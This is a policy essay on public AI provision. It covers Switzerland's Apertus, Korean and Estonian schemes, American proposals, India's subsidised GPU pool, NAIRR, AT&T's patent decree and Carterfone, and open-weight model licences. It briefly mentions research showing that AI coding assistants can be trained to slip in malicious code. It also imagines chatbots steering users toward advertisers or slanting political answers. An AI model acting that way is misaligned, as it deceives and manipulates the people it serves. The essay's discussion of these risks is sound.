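Switzerland has instead published an open model, without promising every resident a chatbot. In September 2025 two public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus, a language model with versions of 8 billion and 70 billion weights. They published the weights, the training code and the means to reconstruct the training data, under a licence that allows commercial use.

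Most people will never run Apertus or any other published model themselves. Public AI, a non-profit project, helps by hosting Apertus on a website where people can use it for free. The project has relied partly on donated computing, so the service could shrink if donors withdrew. Another university or company could then host the same weights the next day. If one of the Korean services closed, its users could try the other two, but they could not count on anyone being able to restore it.

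The Korean default should therefore reach many people, unlike the Swiss one, but it depends on a budget and would be easier to undo. Korea could combine the two approaches by requiring its consortia to publish the weights of the models they use. The public would then keep what it had already funded even if a later government stopped paying for the service. The companies would probably object that this gave their work to competitors.

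Governments can also buy subscriptions to commercial AI. Estonia's AI Leap programme, which the state runs with private partners, started in autumn 2025 with about 20,000 upper-secondary students and 3,000 teachers. Malta gives residents a year's paid subscription after they complete a free course on using AI. Seoul's much smaller scheme gives 1,000 members of the city's learning programme nine paid AI services, including ChatGPT (Lee (2026), *Seoul Learn offers students free access to ChatGPT, other premium AI tools*).

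Buying access to existing models is quick, and it gives people some of the best models available. Who gets access depends on the entry rule. Teenagers at participating schools in Estonia get it almost by default, while residents of Malta have to finish a course first. The course may help people use the tool well, but it will also tend to select those who were already interested.

The main drawbacks of buying commercial subscriptions for everyone are the cost and the control it gives the supplier. At $20 a month, a common price for a basic paid plan, subscriptions for all 51 million South Koreans would cost about $12 billion a year, roughly 60 to 80 times the 2027 budget for AI for All. A national buyer would get a large discount. In 2025 the British technology secretary and OpenAI's chief executive discussed giving all UK residents premium ChatGPT for up to £2 billion, or about £29 a person,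 but the idea went no further. Even at a good price, the supplier would get the profit and the data, and millions of people would be used to its product by the time the government negotiated again.

### The American proposals

The United States has no national service of this kind, but several writers have proposed one. The security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders have argued for one since 2023, in *Build AI by the People, for the People* and later essays. They want publicly funded models that anyone can use or build on, which would compete with private models much as a public health insurance plan would compete with private insurers.

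Their case starts from the premise that people are coming to need AI to work, learn and take part in politics. Kim Yong-beom says much the same when he calls access to AI a "basic right". The premise is plausible but not yet certain, and it does not by itself show that a public service is needed, since companies already give away basic versions of their chatbots.

The argument for public AI also depends on the premise that a few companies control the strongest models and that what earns them money can differ from what is good for users. For instance, a free chatbot might steer a user towards an advertiser's loan, and she could not easily tell. Regulators could forbid this, but they would rely on the companies for most of what they know about how the systems work. A government that built its own models would know more. It would also give the public a yardstick for judging private models, as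 the Tennessee Valley Authority was supposed to do for electricity. If the government ran its model without advertising and published its training methods, private companies would have to explain why they did not do the same.

The last premise is that a democratic government can build something good enough and run it accountably. Ganesh Sitaraman and Alex Pascal argue in *The National Security Case for Public AI* (2024), a Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator paper, that the United States needs this ability anyway, because a state that buys all its AI from a handful of contractors may pay too much and lose the expertise to judge what it is buying. They favour public computing, public models and skilled staff inside government, along with stricter regulation of the private firms.

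The most obvious objection is cost. At Korea's rate of $3 to $4 a person, a service for 340 million Americans would cost $1 billion to $1.4 billion a year. The federal government could afford that, but the figure mostly covers running existing models. Training a new model to match the best private ones would cost far more, and the government would have to do it again every year or so. Supporters can reply that a public service could start from open-weight models, which anyone may download and run, and improve them for public needs. Providing a reliable service this way would cost much less than trying to build the strongest model in the world.

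That reply makes the quality objection more pressing. If the public model is clearly worse, people who can afford something better will use it, and everyone else will get second-rate advice with a government label. The public model would also fail as a yardstick, because companies need not match a service that nobody prefers. The quality problem seems most serious for hard tasks such as legal research. For finding a benefit and completing the form, links to government records may matter more than raw ability, and a public service has an advantage over private ones there.

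Critics also worry about political control of the service, and they worry more the better the service is. A week before an election, a voter might ask a state-funded chatbot whether the government kept its promises on housing. Without ordering a false answer, officials could instruct the model to list achievements first or to decline questions about politics. Schneier and Sanders reply that private companies already make such choices, and that the public cannot vote those companies out. This is true, but governments, unlike private companies, also run the tax office and the police.

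Several designs would reduce the danger. An independent board could run the service, as with some public broadcasters. Because Korea uses three private operators, an official would have to influence all three, although they all depend on the same ministry for chips. Publishing the weights and instructions, which the Swiss approach makes easier, would let outsiders test the model and run an unaltered copy. Haggard finds that Korea has yet to build the capacity to evaluate how AI affects hiring, credit and public services, which suggests that independent checks could lag behind the launch.

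Companies are most likely to object that free public services will crowd them out. A small Korean firm that sells a document assistant for 5,000 won a month will soon compete with three free ones that run on state-funded chips. It could shut down, or it might be able to reach customers only through KakaoTalk. The 30% rule and the 50 billion won for agents give such firms a chance to supply the consortia, but the consortia will largely set the terms. A public service could avoid some of this by offering models and computing to every developer at the same published price. The rural cooperatives showed that public competition can also push private companies to serve more people, though AI companies, unlike the utilities of the 1930s, already offer a lot for free.

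## Subsidised computing in India and the United States

A free chatbot is enough for people who only want to use AI, but building a model or adapting one for a new product also takes GPUs, sometimes dozens of them for weeks. South Korea lends GPUs to the three consortia that run its public service. India offers them at a discount to startups, researchers, students, small firms and public bodies across the country, but only those who apply can get them.

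The scheme is part of the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year programme that the cabinet approved in March 2024 with a budget of ₹10,372 crore, or about $1.2 billion (a crore is ten million). Computing accounts for ₹4,563 crore of that, or 44%, according to the Rajya Sabha's *Progress of IndiaAI Mission* (2024), a written answer to parliament.

### How private clouds supply the chips

Private cloud companies, rather than the government, supply most of the GPUs, at an agreed price. The electronics and IT ministry (MeitY) described the process in a press release, *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025). In August 2024 the ministry asked companies to quote an hourly price for each type of chip. Nineteen applied and ten passed the technical review. The lowest bid for each chip set its price, and the other bidders could also supply that chip if they matched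 it. For example, E2E Networks bid ₹170 an hour for the H100 SXM, an Nvidia chip widely used for training. A rival that had quoted ₹300 could supply the chip only if it lowered its price to ₹170.

India's original target was 10,000 GPUs, and by February 2026 the pool had more than 38,000. *Democratising AI in India* (2026), a government briefing from PIB, gives the price as ₹65 an hour, about 75 US cents. That figure is an average across very different chips, after the subsidy. The average lowest bid was ₹115, according to Rajya Sabha (2025).

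Chips for training large models cost more. IndiaAI's *Ready Reckoner for Compute Users* lists a machine with eight H100s at ₹1,224 an hour in March 2026, or ₹153 per GPU. The newer B200 costs ₹323. These seem to be pre-subsidy prices, because taking 40% off ₹153 leaves about ₹92, the subsidised H100 price in Lokmat Times' *IndiaAI Mission* (2025).

The Indian government pays up to 40% of an approved user's computing bill. It pays the whole bill for selected foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that other developers can adapt, according to Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups*.

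Suppose a startup in Pune wants 64 H100s for 30 days, or 46,080 GPU-hours, to train a speech model for Marathi. At the portal's price, this costs ₹7.05 million. The state pays ₹2.82 million and the startup pays ₹4.23 million, or about $49,000. At ₹480 an hour, the ministry's market price for the same chip in January 2025, the startup would pay ₹22.1 million, or about $256,000.

### From application to a running chip

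*Democratising Compute in India*, by the Indian policy research centre Takshashila Institution, explains that startups like the one in Pune need official recognition and some experience with AI to qualify. Researchers need an h-index of at least 5, meaning at least five papers with at least five citations each, or an equivalent record. Applicants then submit a project proposal with a technical plan, the expected impact and an estimated bill.

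IndiaAI automatically approves requests for less than 5,000 GPU-hours. The startup's 64 chips would use that up in a little over three days, so its request goes to a committee. The committee accepts requests from the 1st to the 25th of each month and publishes its decisions on the 10th of the next month. A startup that applies on 2 March hears on 10 April, but one that misses the 25 March deadline has to wait until 10 May. If its request is approved, the startup must start using the chips within 30 days or lose the approval.

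The hardware was also slow to arrive. By mid-2025 cloud providers had installed about 17,300 GPUs, but two of the first ten suppliers, Jio Platforms and CtrlS, had not yet deployed theirs (Inc42's *Over 17K GPUs Installed Under IndiaAI Mission*). Members of a parliamentary committee later complained about the delays. According to ThePrint's *MeitY failed to convince finance ministry for funds for key tech initiatives* (2026), officials attributed the mission's slow spending to the time it took to set up institutions, consult people and write guidelines.

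Many of the chips are idle. Takshashila Institution counted just over 300 users, and 15,114 of about 40,000 GPUs in use. The website veda.ng relays lower figures that the Economic Times took from an IndiaAI letter to the suppliers. Of the 33,099 GPUs the suppliers had committed, IndiaAI had assigned 12,638, and users were running only 7,418, or 22% of those committed. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) reports that a senior official conceded in October 2026 that there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now".

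Indian startups may need GPUs even when use is low. In *India's AI compute race*, Singh (2026) quotes the cloud consultant Abhijeet Kate, who says that more than 60% of the startups requesting access want GPUs for inference, which means running a trained model for their customers. Such a startup needs the same chips every day for years, at a predictable price, because it often promises its customers a fixed price. A discount is of limited use if the startup cannot count on having the chips next month. Kate complains of short contracts and uncertain prices, and says that a seven-day limit on leases puts even fine-tuning (adapting an existing model) at risk.

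### Who received the hours

IndiaAI's portal lists a total allocated subsidy of ₹1,326 crore, or about $150 million. Most of it went to a handful of model builders. In February 2026, when the total was a little over ₹1,100 crore, Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026) calculated that more than 85% of it, or at least ₹935 crore, was for developing Indian generative models. The builders' share of today's total is about 70% if they have received nothing since, and nearly 88% if they have received all of the increase.

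The split looks even more uneven in GPU-hours. The news agency ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) reports that by August 2026 the government had approved 237 projects for a combined 9.3 million GPU-hours. Sarvam AI, a startup that builds models for Indian languages, received 4,096 H100s for six months, or nearly 18 million GPU-hours. The 237 projects therefore cannot include Sarvam's, which received almost twice as much computing as all of them combined. At the average bid of ₹115 per GPU-hour and a 40% subsidy, the 237 projects would cost the state about ₹43 crore, or 3% of the portal's total. If they all used B200s, they would cost about ₹120 crore, or 9%.

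Support is also uneven among the model builders. Business Today's *India accelerates AI development by backing 12 AI projects* (2026) lists planned support for twelve of them, totalling ₹2,194 crore. BharatGen, a consortium led by the engineering institute IIT Bombay, accounts for almost half, and Sarvam for ₹247 crore. The two smallest awards are below ₹3 crore each. The plans far exceed the portal's total, so the builders' share could still grow, though BharatGen's money also pays for staff.

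By early 2026 the government had not yet paid most of the promised subsidy. The entire mission, including scholarships and datasets, spent ₹19 crore in its first financial year and ₹257 crore in the first nine months of the second, according to a March 2026 report by parliament's Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology. The ₹1,100 crore that Takshashila Institution describes as disbursed therefore cannot all have been. The ministry asked for ₹2,000 crore for 2026–27 and got half, so a startup with an approved project still depends on later budgets.

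There is a reasonable case for concentrating the chips. Hari Balaji of the consultancy EY India told Singh that subsidised GPUs should go to "a few deserving players" because the benefits of scale grow disproportionately for the most advanced models. Sarvam's 4,096 chips could have supplied 64 teams like the one in Pune with enough computing to train a speech model each, but not a large general-purpose model in a reasonable time. Sarvam has since launched models with 30 billion and 105 billion weights.

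Private investors also chose Sarvam, which raised $346 million of the $399 million that went to startups building AI for Indian languages in 2026, according to Business Standard's *Sarvam dominates Indic AI funding in 2026 with 87% share* (2026). This may mean that the selectors chose well, or that they subsidised a company that could have paid for its own GPUs. Sarvam got its GPUs in 2025, before this money arrived, so the subsidy may have helped it attract the investors. If so, the policy succeeded, but public money also widened the gap between Sarvam and its rivals.

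The companies keep the intellectual property in the models, but the state may take 1–2% of Sarvam's shares in return for the computing, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam*. At the report's valuation of $1.5 billion, the stake would be worth $15 million to $30 million, compared with Sarvam's computing bill of about $29 million. Other Indian developers benefit mainly when builders release their models for download, as BharatGen plans to do.

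### The American research resource

The United States has a scheme with a narrower purpose. The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) began as a pilot in January 2024 under the National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds much of the country's academic research. It gives researchers and teachers free access to computing, data and models. Some of these resources come from federal supercomputers, and the rest from companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI. Researchers apply with a short proposal, and reviewers consider new proposals every month.

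After two years, the pilot had supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students in all 50 states, with help from 13 federal agencies and 28 private contributors, according to NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years*. One team, at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette, found that an attacker could train AI coding assistants to slip malicious code into programs that otherwise looked normal. Another is using 134 million captioned images to train a model to recognise crop pests.

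NSF reports that many teams would have found their research difficult or impossible without this access. That is plausible for a university with few GPUs of its own, but NSF runs the programme and has an interest in its success. A comparison with teams whose proposals narrowly failed would be better evidence. The number of projects is also a poor measure of how much computing each one got.

The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, according to GovExec's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure*. In September NSF announced a permanent operations centre, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center with a partner in Texas, that will run the national portal, train users and coordinate the suppliers. NSF says the pilot had supported more than 800 projects by then.

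Even a permanent office would not guarantee the supply of computing. Federal and private providers will still contribute it, and a company can stop donating when its own customers want the capacity. Companies do have a reason to continue, because students who learn on their tools may keep using them at work. Federal support could also be cut. Since April 2025, NSF has cancelled many research grants, including some on detecting deepfakes, after a review deemed them too focused on diversity. These grants were not NAIRR allocations, but NSF leads NAIRR as well.

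### Applications, vouchers and entitlements

India and the United States both allocate subsidised computing through applications. This lets reviewers favour promising projects, but it also favours people who are good at writing proposals. Omprakash Subbarao, who heads a research company at the Indian Institute of Science, told Singh that even a simple queue would help institutions that already have administrative staff. Subbarao would give researchers in multilingual AI and safety a baseline allocation with very little paperwork. Startups with useful products would get a first allocation and could earn more by showing results.

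Other governments have changed who decides which projects get computing time. Europe's AI Factories, a network of public supercomputing centres, give small companies free computing time and handle the smallest requests in the order they arrive. The British government's 2025 AI plan called for programme directors with wide freedom to award time on the UK's AI Research Resource to projects they consider important. California has not settled on a rule, but a 2025 state law created a consortium that must propose a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster, by 1 January 2027.

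The Takshashila Institution wants India to issue vouchers instead, which developers could spend on any cloud that meets common technical standards. The Pune startup could start work the day its voucher arrived, using software it already knows. In return, developers would have to publish the models and datasets they produce, so that other developers would also benefit from the public money.

Someone would still have to decide who gets a voucher, and India could lose its low prices. The state pays ₹2.82 million of the Pune startup's bill, and the startup pays the other ₹4.23 million. Together, that buys 30 days on 64 chips at ₹153 per chip per hour. At ₹480, the same money would last less than ten days. A voucher scheme would therefore work better if cloud providers had to accept an agreed price as well as common standards.

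An entitlement to computing would not require selecting recipients. On the *All-In* podcast in May 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested "universal basic compute" as an alternative to a universal basic income. Everybody would receive a share of the computing behind a future AI model, which they could use, sell or donate to a cause such as cancer research. If the shares arrived automatically, this would be a default, unlike a scheme that requires people to apply.

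Running day and night, the 38,000 GPUs in India's pool would supply about 333 million GPU-hours a year. An equal share for each of the 1.34 billion living people with an Aadhaar (national identity) number would be about 15 minutes a year. Even at half the speed assumed earlier for South Korea's newer chips, that is enough to produce about twelve 500-token answers per person every day.

A yearly share of 15 minutes is almost useless for building AI. The Pune startup would need the shares of about 186,000 people for its training run. It would have to buy them, and many people would probably sell, although each share is worth only about ₹28 at the average bid. The entitlement would then give sellers only a very small cash payment, and brokers who collected shares in bulk would keep part of it. Spreading the gains from building AI therefore seems to require some way of choosing projects, even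 if the gains from using it can go to everyone.

### Clouds, chip makers and the size of the public pool

Any subsidy for computing goes to the companies that supply the computing, so the money may end up as their profit. Suppose the state pays 40% of each bill and a cloud provider responds by raising its price from ₹153 to ₹255. The user still pays ₹153, and the provider keeps the entire subsidy. India's bidding rule prevents this by fixing the price, much as the Rural Electrification Administration protected its loans by refusing projects with expensive wholesale power.

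The bidding may have helped users more than the subsidy did. The Pune startup pays ₹17.9 million less than it would at the ministry's market price, and the state contributes only ₹2.8 million of that. But the ministry's market prices are a doubtful benchmark. The same table lists ₹480 for a single H100 and about ₹1,400 for each H100 in a machine with eight. If the startup could rent elsewhere for ₹240 an hour, its saving would be ₹6.8 million, and the subsidy would account for about 41% of that.

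Cloud firms have gained business too. *Govt Spending on AI Makes India a Draw for Cloud Firms* (Das, 2025) reports strong growth at Jio Platforms, Tata Communications and Yotta. In the early rounds, though, cloud firms carried the risk that nobody would rent their chips, and many chips have stayed idle. The government is now moving this risk to taxpayers. In the latest round, for 10,000 more GPUs, it plans to buy five years of GPU time in advance and hand it out as people apply. It will probably also encourage the firms to sell capacity abroad at commercial rates.

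If the state bought every chip-hour over those five years at the earlier average of ₹115, it would owe about ₹5,000 crore, more than the mission's whole computing budget. It will presumably buy fewer hours or pay a lower rate. Even so, the cloud providers would be paid whether or not Indian developers used the chips, which makes the objection about profits stronger than it was in 2025.

Nvidia is in a safer position than the cloud providers. At least 77% of the 18,693 GPUs in the first round were Nvidia H100s and H200s, and the company earns money when a cloud provider buys them, even if no one rents them. BharatGen told Business Today (2025) that most of its grant would go to GPUs and other computing, and less than a quarter to staff.

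In *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, Sahdev (2026) argues that computing is the wrong thing to subsidise. Computing gets cheaper every year without public help, so the subsidy mostly brings projects forward by a few years. Nobody else has the government's reason to collect good data in India's many languages, yet that work gets far less money. This is a strong argument against spending so much of the budget on chips, but a less convincing one for ending the subsidy, because a few years can decide whether a startup survives, and its competitors abroad are not waiting for prices to fall.

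The public pool is also much smaller than private ones. Elon Musk said in July 2025 that xAI was training its models on 230,000 GPUs at one site, six times as many as India now offers to the whole country. Google is spending $15 billion on a single AI hub in Visakhapatnam, according to PIB. That is about 28 times what the IndiaAI Mission set aside for computing over five years. A public pool of this size can support a Marathi speech model or a study of insecure code, but it cannot give Indian developers as a group anything close to the computing of one leading AI company.

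## The Bell System's patents and telephone sockets

For much of the twentieth century, Americans who wanted to build on telephone technology needed approval from one company, AT&T, much as anyone in India who wants a large amount of subsidised computing now needs approval from a committee. In 1956 a legal settlement ended AT&T's power to refuse licences for its existing patents. By the end of 1977, regulators had also ended its power to decide what customers could plug into a telephone line.

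AT&T and its subsidiaries, together known as the Bell System, controlled 98% of the long-distance telephone facilities in the United States and 85% of the local ones. The local companies bought their equipment from Western Electric, another subsidiary, which made more than 90% of American telephone equipment. Scientists at Bell Labs, the research subsidiary, invented the transistor, the small electronic switch and amplifier on which modern computers depend.

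### The 1956 consent decree

The US government sued AT&T in 1949 for shutting rivals out of the equipment market, partly by refusing to license its patents. It wanted to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split it into three competing companies. The Defense Department relied on Bell Labs for military research and lobbied against a breakup. In 1954 AT&T offered to license all its patents at reasonable royalties as an alternative to the breakup.

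The case ended in January 1956 with a consent decree, a settlement that a court can enforce. AT&T kept Western Electric, but it had to stay out of every business except telecommunications. It also had to license its 7,820 existing patents free of charge to any applicant except three large companies that already exchanged patents with it. Legally requiring a patent owner to let others use an invention is called compulsory licensing. AT&T could still charge reasonable royalties on later patents. Gilbert (2019) notes that AT&T could also require applicants to license their own relevant patents in return, and that it might have licensed its inventions even without the decree.

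Before the decree, AT&T charged royalties of 1% to 6% of the sale price, and less if the other company had patents to trade. It could also refuse to grant a licence. Suppose a new firm with no patents wanted to use a Bell circuit in a $200 measuring instrument. At 5%, it would owe AT&T $10 on each one. After the decree, the firm still had to apply for a licence, but the licence was free and AT&T could not refuse.

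### Who used the patents

Inventors must cite the earlier patents they build on, even when those patents are free to use, so citations give a rough measure of later invention. Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, compared 4,533 Bell patents from before 1949 with 70,180 patents owned by others. They matched each Bell patent with patents from the same year and technology class that had received the same number of citations before 1949.

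Other companies cited the two groups about equally often until 1954. From 1955 to 1960, they cited the Bell patents 17% more often than they would have without the decree. For every hundred Bell patents, that means about 13.5 citations a year instead of 11.5. The gap closed around 1960, when the average Bell patent in the sample expired.

The rise began a year before the decree, and Watzinger and colleagues attribute this early start to AT&T's 1954 offer. AT&T also seems to have prepared for the decree. From early 1955, its pending patents took longer to be granted than similar ones from other companies, and AT&T could still charge royalties on any patent granted after the decree.

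About 70% of the increase came from individual inventors and companies that were both young and small, although they made only a third of all citations to Bell patents. They cited Bell patents 32% more often, compared with about 6% for everyone else. Four large companies that already had patent agreements with AT&T showed no increase. This is good evidence that the licences caused the rise, because a general surge of interest in Bell's technologies should have affected those four companies too.

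The extra patents were worth up to $5.7 billion in today's dollars, or $5.8 billion in the version of the study that the American Economic Association's *Antitrust and innovation* (2021) summarises. The estimate is an upper limit because it assumes that nobody would have made the new inventions without the free licences.

The decree may also have had a longer effect. Watzinger and colleagues compared narrow fields of technology that contained a free Bell patent with related fields that did not. Between 1955 and 1960, other companies applied for about 25% more patents in the fields with Bell patents, and the gap kept growing afterwards. But the gap had begun to widen in 1953, so the decree cannot have caused all of it.

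### Why telephone equipment did not change

Nearly all the extra citations came from outside telephone equipment, in fields such as measuring instruments, audio equipment and motor vehicles. The published version of the study, by Watzinger and colleagues (2020), also finds a lasting rise in innovation only outside telecommunications. This happened even though the government had sued to open up the telephone equipment market, and about 42% of the free patents were in that field.

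A company could now copy Bell's telephone technology for free, but it had almost no one to sell to, because the local Bell companies still bought from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else. A witness told Congress that permission to use a patent was "rather a useless thing" without a market for the product. AT&T had no such hold over customers in other industries, and the decree kept it from entering those industries.

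The free licences therefore shared widely the gains from building on AT&T's patents. AT&T had offered to give up control of those patents, but it kept control of its customers, from whom it earned its money. Its share price rose by about 11% relative to other large companies in early 1954, as the outline of a settlement emerged. The rise does not show that the patents were worthless to AT&T, because investors were probably relieved that it would avoid a breakup.

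### The transistor and standard terms

AT&T shared its transistor technology before the decree required it to. In April 1952, while the antitrust case was still in court, it taught more than 100 people from about 40 companies how to make transistors. More than 30 companies then bought licences on the same published terms, each paying a $25,000 advance on royalties. At the 2% rate that AT&T charged from 1953, the advance covered royalties on the first $1.25 million of transistor sales. Sony, then a struggling young company, bought a licence in 1953 and used the technology to make pocket radios, selling more than 1.5 million of them.

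*Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger, 2021) found that after 1952, citations to the transistor patents rose by about 130% relative to similar patents. Citations did not rise further when the consent decree cut the royalty to zero in 1956. This suggests that a small company gains more from knowing it can get a licence on standard terms than from paying nothing for it. A developer that publishes an AI model for anyone to download under a standard licence also spares newcomers from having to negotiate.

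The 130% figure is uncertain, since few inventions resemble the transistor closely enough for a fair comparison. An estimate in the 2017 study, based on a wider set of patents, was 52%. The training also makes it hard to isolate the effect of the licences. Companies that attended the sessions had the largest increase in inventions relative to their earlier record, but most of the additional citations came from inventors who had not attended. Some of the inventions that followed might have appeared anyway, only a few years later.

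### From Hush-A-Phone to Carterfone

AT&T's tariff, the published terms of its service, banned customers from attaching any device "not furnished by the telephone company" to its lines, and AT&T could cut off customers who used one. (Some AI companies' terms now restrict what customers may build with their models.) The ban even covered the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that snapped onto a telephone so that people nearby could not overhear the speaker. Its maker had sold more than 125,000 since 1921.

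The maker complained in 1948 to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone service. Seven years later, the FCC accepted that the cup did no physical damage to the network but upheld the ban, because the cup could make the speaker sound faint and distorted. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned the decision in *Hush-a-phone Corporation and Harry C. Tuttle, Petitioners, v. United States of America* (1956). The judges pointed out that customers could muffle their voices just as well by cupping a hand over the mouthpiece. They held that people may use their telephones in ways that are "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental".

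The judges also commented on the default but did not rule on it. AT&T could sell equipment until the FCC told it to stop, while its rival had to wait for the FCC's permission to start. This seemed "inherently unfair" to them, and slow decisions made it worse. Some of the Hush-A-Phone's distributors had already given up selling it.

AT&T revised its tariff in 1957 but still banned devices that connected its network to other systems. One banned device was the Carterfone, a cradle for an ordinary telephone handset that passed speech between a phone call and a two-way radio. An oil company could use it to put a caller through to a crew in the field. Its inventor, Thomas Carter, had sold about 3,500 by 1966.

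By then, Bernard Strassburg, the FCC official in charge of telephone regulation, had another reason to question the ban. According to History of Computer Communications' *The FCC and Computer Inquiry I 1966-1967*, he realised that people would want to connect computers by telephone and that AT&T would resist. Temin recounts that Strassburg made AT&T explain exactly how the Carterfone would damage its network before the FCC would ban the device.

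AT&T argued that it was responsible for the telephone system and so had to control every part of it. The FCC replied in *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (1968) that AT&T could still ban harmful devices and set reasonable technical standards for the rest. It struck down the general ban instead of exempting only the Carterfone, which would have forced the maker of every later device to fight its own case.

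### A published standard and a standard plug

AT&T's next tariff, in 1969, let customers attach their own equipment, but only through a protective device supplied by the telephone company. The part that signalled to the network also had to come from the company. The FCC's example of such a part was an ordinary dial telephone. Inventors no longer needed AT&T's approval for a new product, but their customers still needed a part from AT&T. History of Computer Communications' *CPE Certification and Computer Inquiry II* reports that there were nearly 100 kinds of protective device by 1974. By 1972, more than 10,000 of the devices were in use for modems alone, which let computers exchange data over telephone lines.

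In 1975 the FCC decided to replace the protective devices with registration. The Fourth Circuit's *North Carolina Utilities Commission et al., Petitioners, v. Federal Communications Commission* (1977) explains that a manufacturer had to show that a model met published technical requirements and register it once, after which customers could connect any unit directly. The telephone companies had to register their own equipment too, so they could not hold rivals to a stricter standard. Telephone companies and state regulators challenged the rules, but the court upheld them in March 1977, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case that autumn.

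The FCC also specified standard plugs and jacks in the late 1970s. A small company that designed an answering machine could have the model tested, register it and sell it in shops across the country. Buyers could plug it in at home, and neither they nor the company had to ask AT&T for anything. Modem makers could do the same, and many households later used modems to reach the internet for the first time.

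The standard replaced AT&T's permission with a rule that a newcomer could read before spending money on a product. The registration programme ran to 112 pages of procedures and specifications, so meeting the standard still took effort, but a company with no influence and nothing to trade could meet it as well as a large one could. In effect, the manufacturer did the paperwork for its customers.

The free patents and the open socket would probably have helped telephone makers more if they had come at the same time. US patents then lasted 17 years from the date of issue, so the last of the patents freed in 1956 expired in early 1973. Direct connection under the registration rules began more than four years later.

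An established company could still try to shape the standard in its own favour. In its *2000 Biennial Regulatory Review of Adopting Technical Criteria and Approving Terminal Equipment* (2001), the FCC gave private bodies the job of setting technical criteria and approving equipment. A new manufacturer now depends on those bodies to keep the requirements fair, though the rules remain public and no single telephone company can reject its product.

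### Network safety, local bills and research

State regulators feared that customers' equipment would damage the network. In 1973 they published a study of 1,523 cases of trouble and concluded that such equipment had already made telephone service worse. Five weeks later, the FCC reported that the data showed no statistically meaningful difference between customers' equipment and the telephone companies' own. The FCC's comparison is more useful, because the companies' telephones broke down too. But it could not show whether direct connection was safe, since customers still had to use AT&T's protective devices. The survival of the registration system is better evidence that direct connection is safe. The FCC still maintains the system, although manufacturers now file with certification bodies or an industry council.

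The regulators also worried that competition in equipment could raise local telephone bills, because AT&T used profits from equipment and long-distance calls to keep local service cheap. A business that bought its own switchboard might save money while a household with one rented telephone paid more. The concern was reasonable, but the size of the subsidy is hard to judge from AT&T's accounts. The government could have subsidised basic lines directly without banning other companies' equipment.

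Bell Labs' staff grew from 10,000 in 1955 to 15,000 in 1965, and AT&T's research spending kept pace with its revenue. This is evidence against another objection, that companies will do less research if they have to share the results. Bell Labs did build on its own earlier patents less after the decree, but the drop was less than a third as large as the rise among other companies. The decree also shifted its research towards telecommunications, the only business AT&T could still enter.

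Some people blame weaker monopoly power for the later decline of Bell Labs. The 1984 breakup of the Bell System, which followed a second antitrust case, is a more plausible cause than the 1956 decree, because the Bell System still spent 2% to 3% of its revenue on research as late as 1982. The breakup separated AT&T from the local telephone companies, whose steady income had helped pay for research with no immediate use. The public may well have lost valuable research as a result, even if it gained from competition.

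AT&T was also an unusual company. Regulators set its prices to give it a steady return on its investments, so it could keep paying for research even when others used the results for free. It could also charge royalties on new patents. Watzinger and colleagues say it would be surprising if other companies responded to compulsory licensing as AT&T did. A company that has to recover its research costs by selling products in a competitive market could lose much more by sharing its inventions, and might reasonably invest less in new ones.

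## Downloadable models and the companies that build on them

A licence for a Bell patent let a company use an invention, but the company still had to turn it into a product. A developer that publishes a model's weights provides something that already works. Anyone with enough computing power can run the model that day, train it further on their own data or sell access to it. The developer cannot take back copies that others have downloaded.

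### What publication changes

Suppose a travel agency builds its customer service on a closed model, one that people can use only through services its developer permits. The developer sets the price and can retire the model when it releases a new one. If the agency uses an open-weight model instead, it can keep a copy for as long as it likes. It doesn't need its own GPUs, because it can pay a host, a company that runs models on its own computers and sells access. If one host raises its price, the agency can move to another that runs the same weights.

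*The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) compared the markets for open and closed models on OpenRouter, a platform that lets software developers reach many models through one account. Sixteen hosts offered DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft sold GPT-5. Five providers sold Anthropic's closed Claude Sonnet 4, but all at the same price. Open models with more hosts tended to be cheaper, though the correlation was weak (−0.23).

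The best open-weight models need expensive hardware. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the best model for a single server scores ten points below the leader on a widely used index of AI ability, and the best model for a single GPU scores 23 points below the leader. Most people therefore use open-weight models inside a company's product, often without knowing it.

Even a company that has a model's weights usually can't rebuild the model from scratch. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the description of training data that the Open Source Initiative requires in its standard definition of open-source AI. A company can adapt the model it has, but it depends on the developer for a successor.

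### Which licence terms break the default

The simplest licences come from ordinary software. The MIT licence, which DeepSeek used for its R1 model, lets anyone use, change and sell the work as long as they keep the copyright notice. Apache 2.0, which Alibaba has used for many of its Qwen models, also grants rights to any patents the contributors hold in the work. A user loses those patent rights only by claiming in a lawsuit that the work infringes a patent. Under either licence, a newcomer can start building after reading a page or two, without asking permission.

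Meta wrote its own licence for Llama, for several years the best-known family of open-weight models. A company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when a version came out had to ask Meta for permission to use it, which Meta could refuse. This shut out only a few very large rivals. A startup that grew past 700 million users later could keep using the version it had.

Other Llama terms affected many more people. Meta banned certain uses and could end the licence of anyone who broke the terms, which required them to delete the model. Meta could not erase a copy on somebody else's server, but a company with customers and lawyers would be unlikely to keep using it. For Llama 4, in 2025, Meta also withheld the licence rights from individuals and companies based in the European Union, so a startup in Lyon could download the model but could not lawfully build on it.

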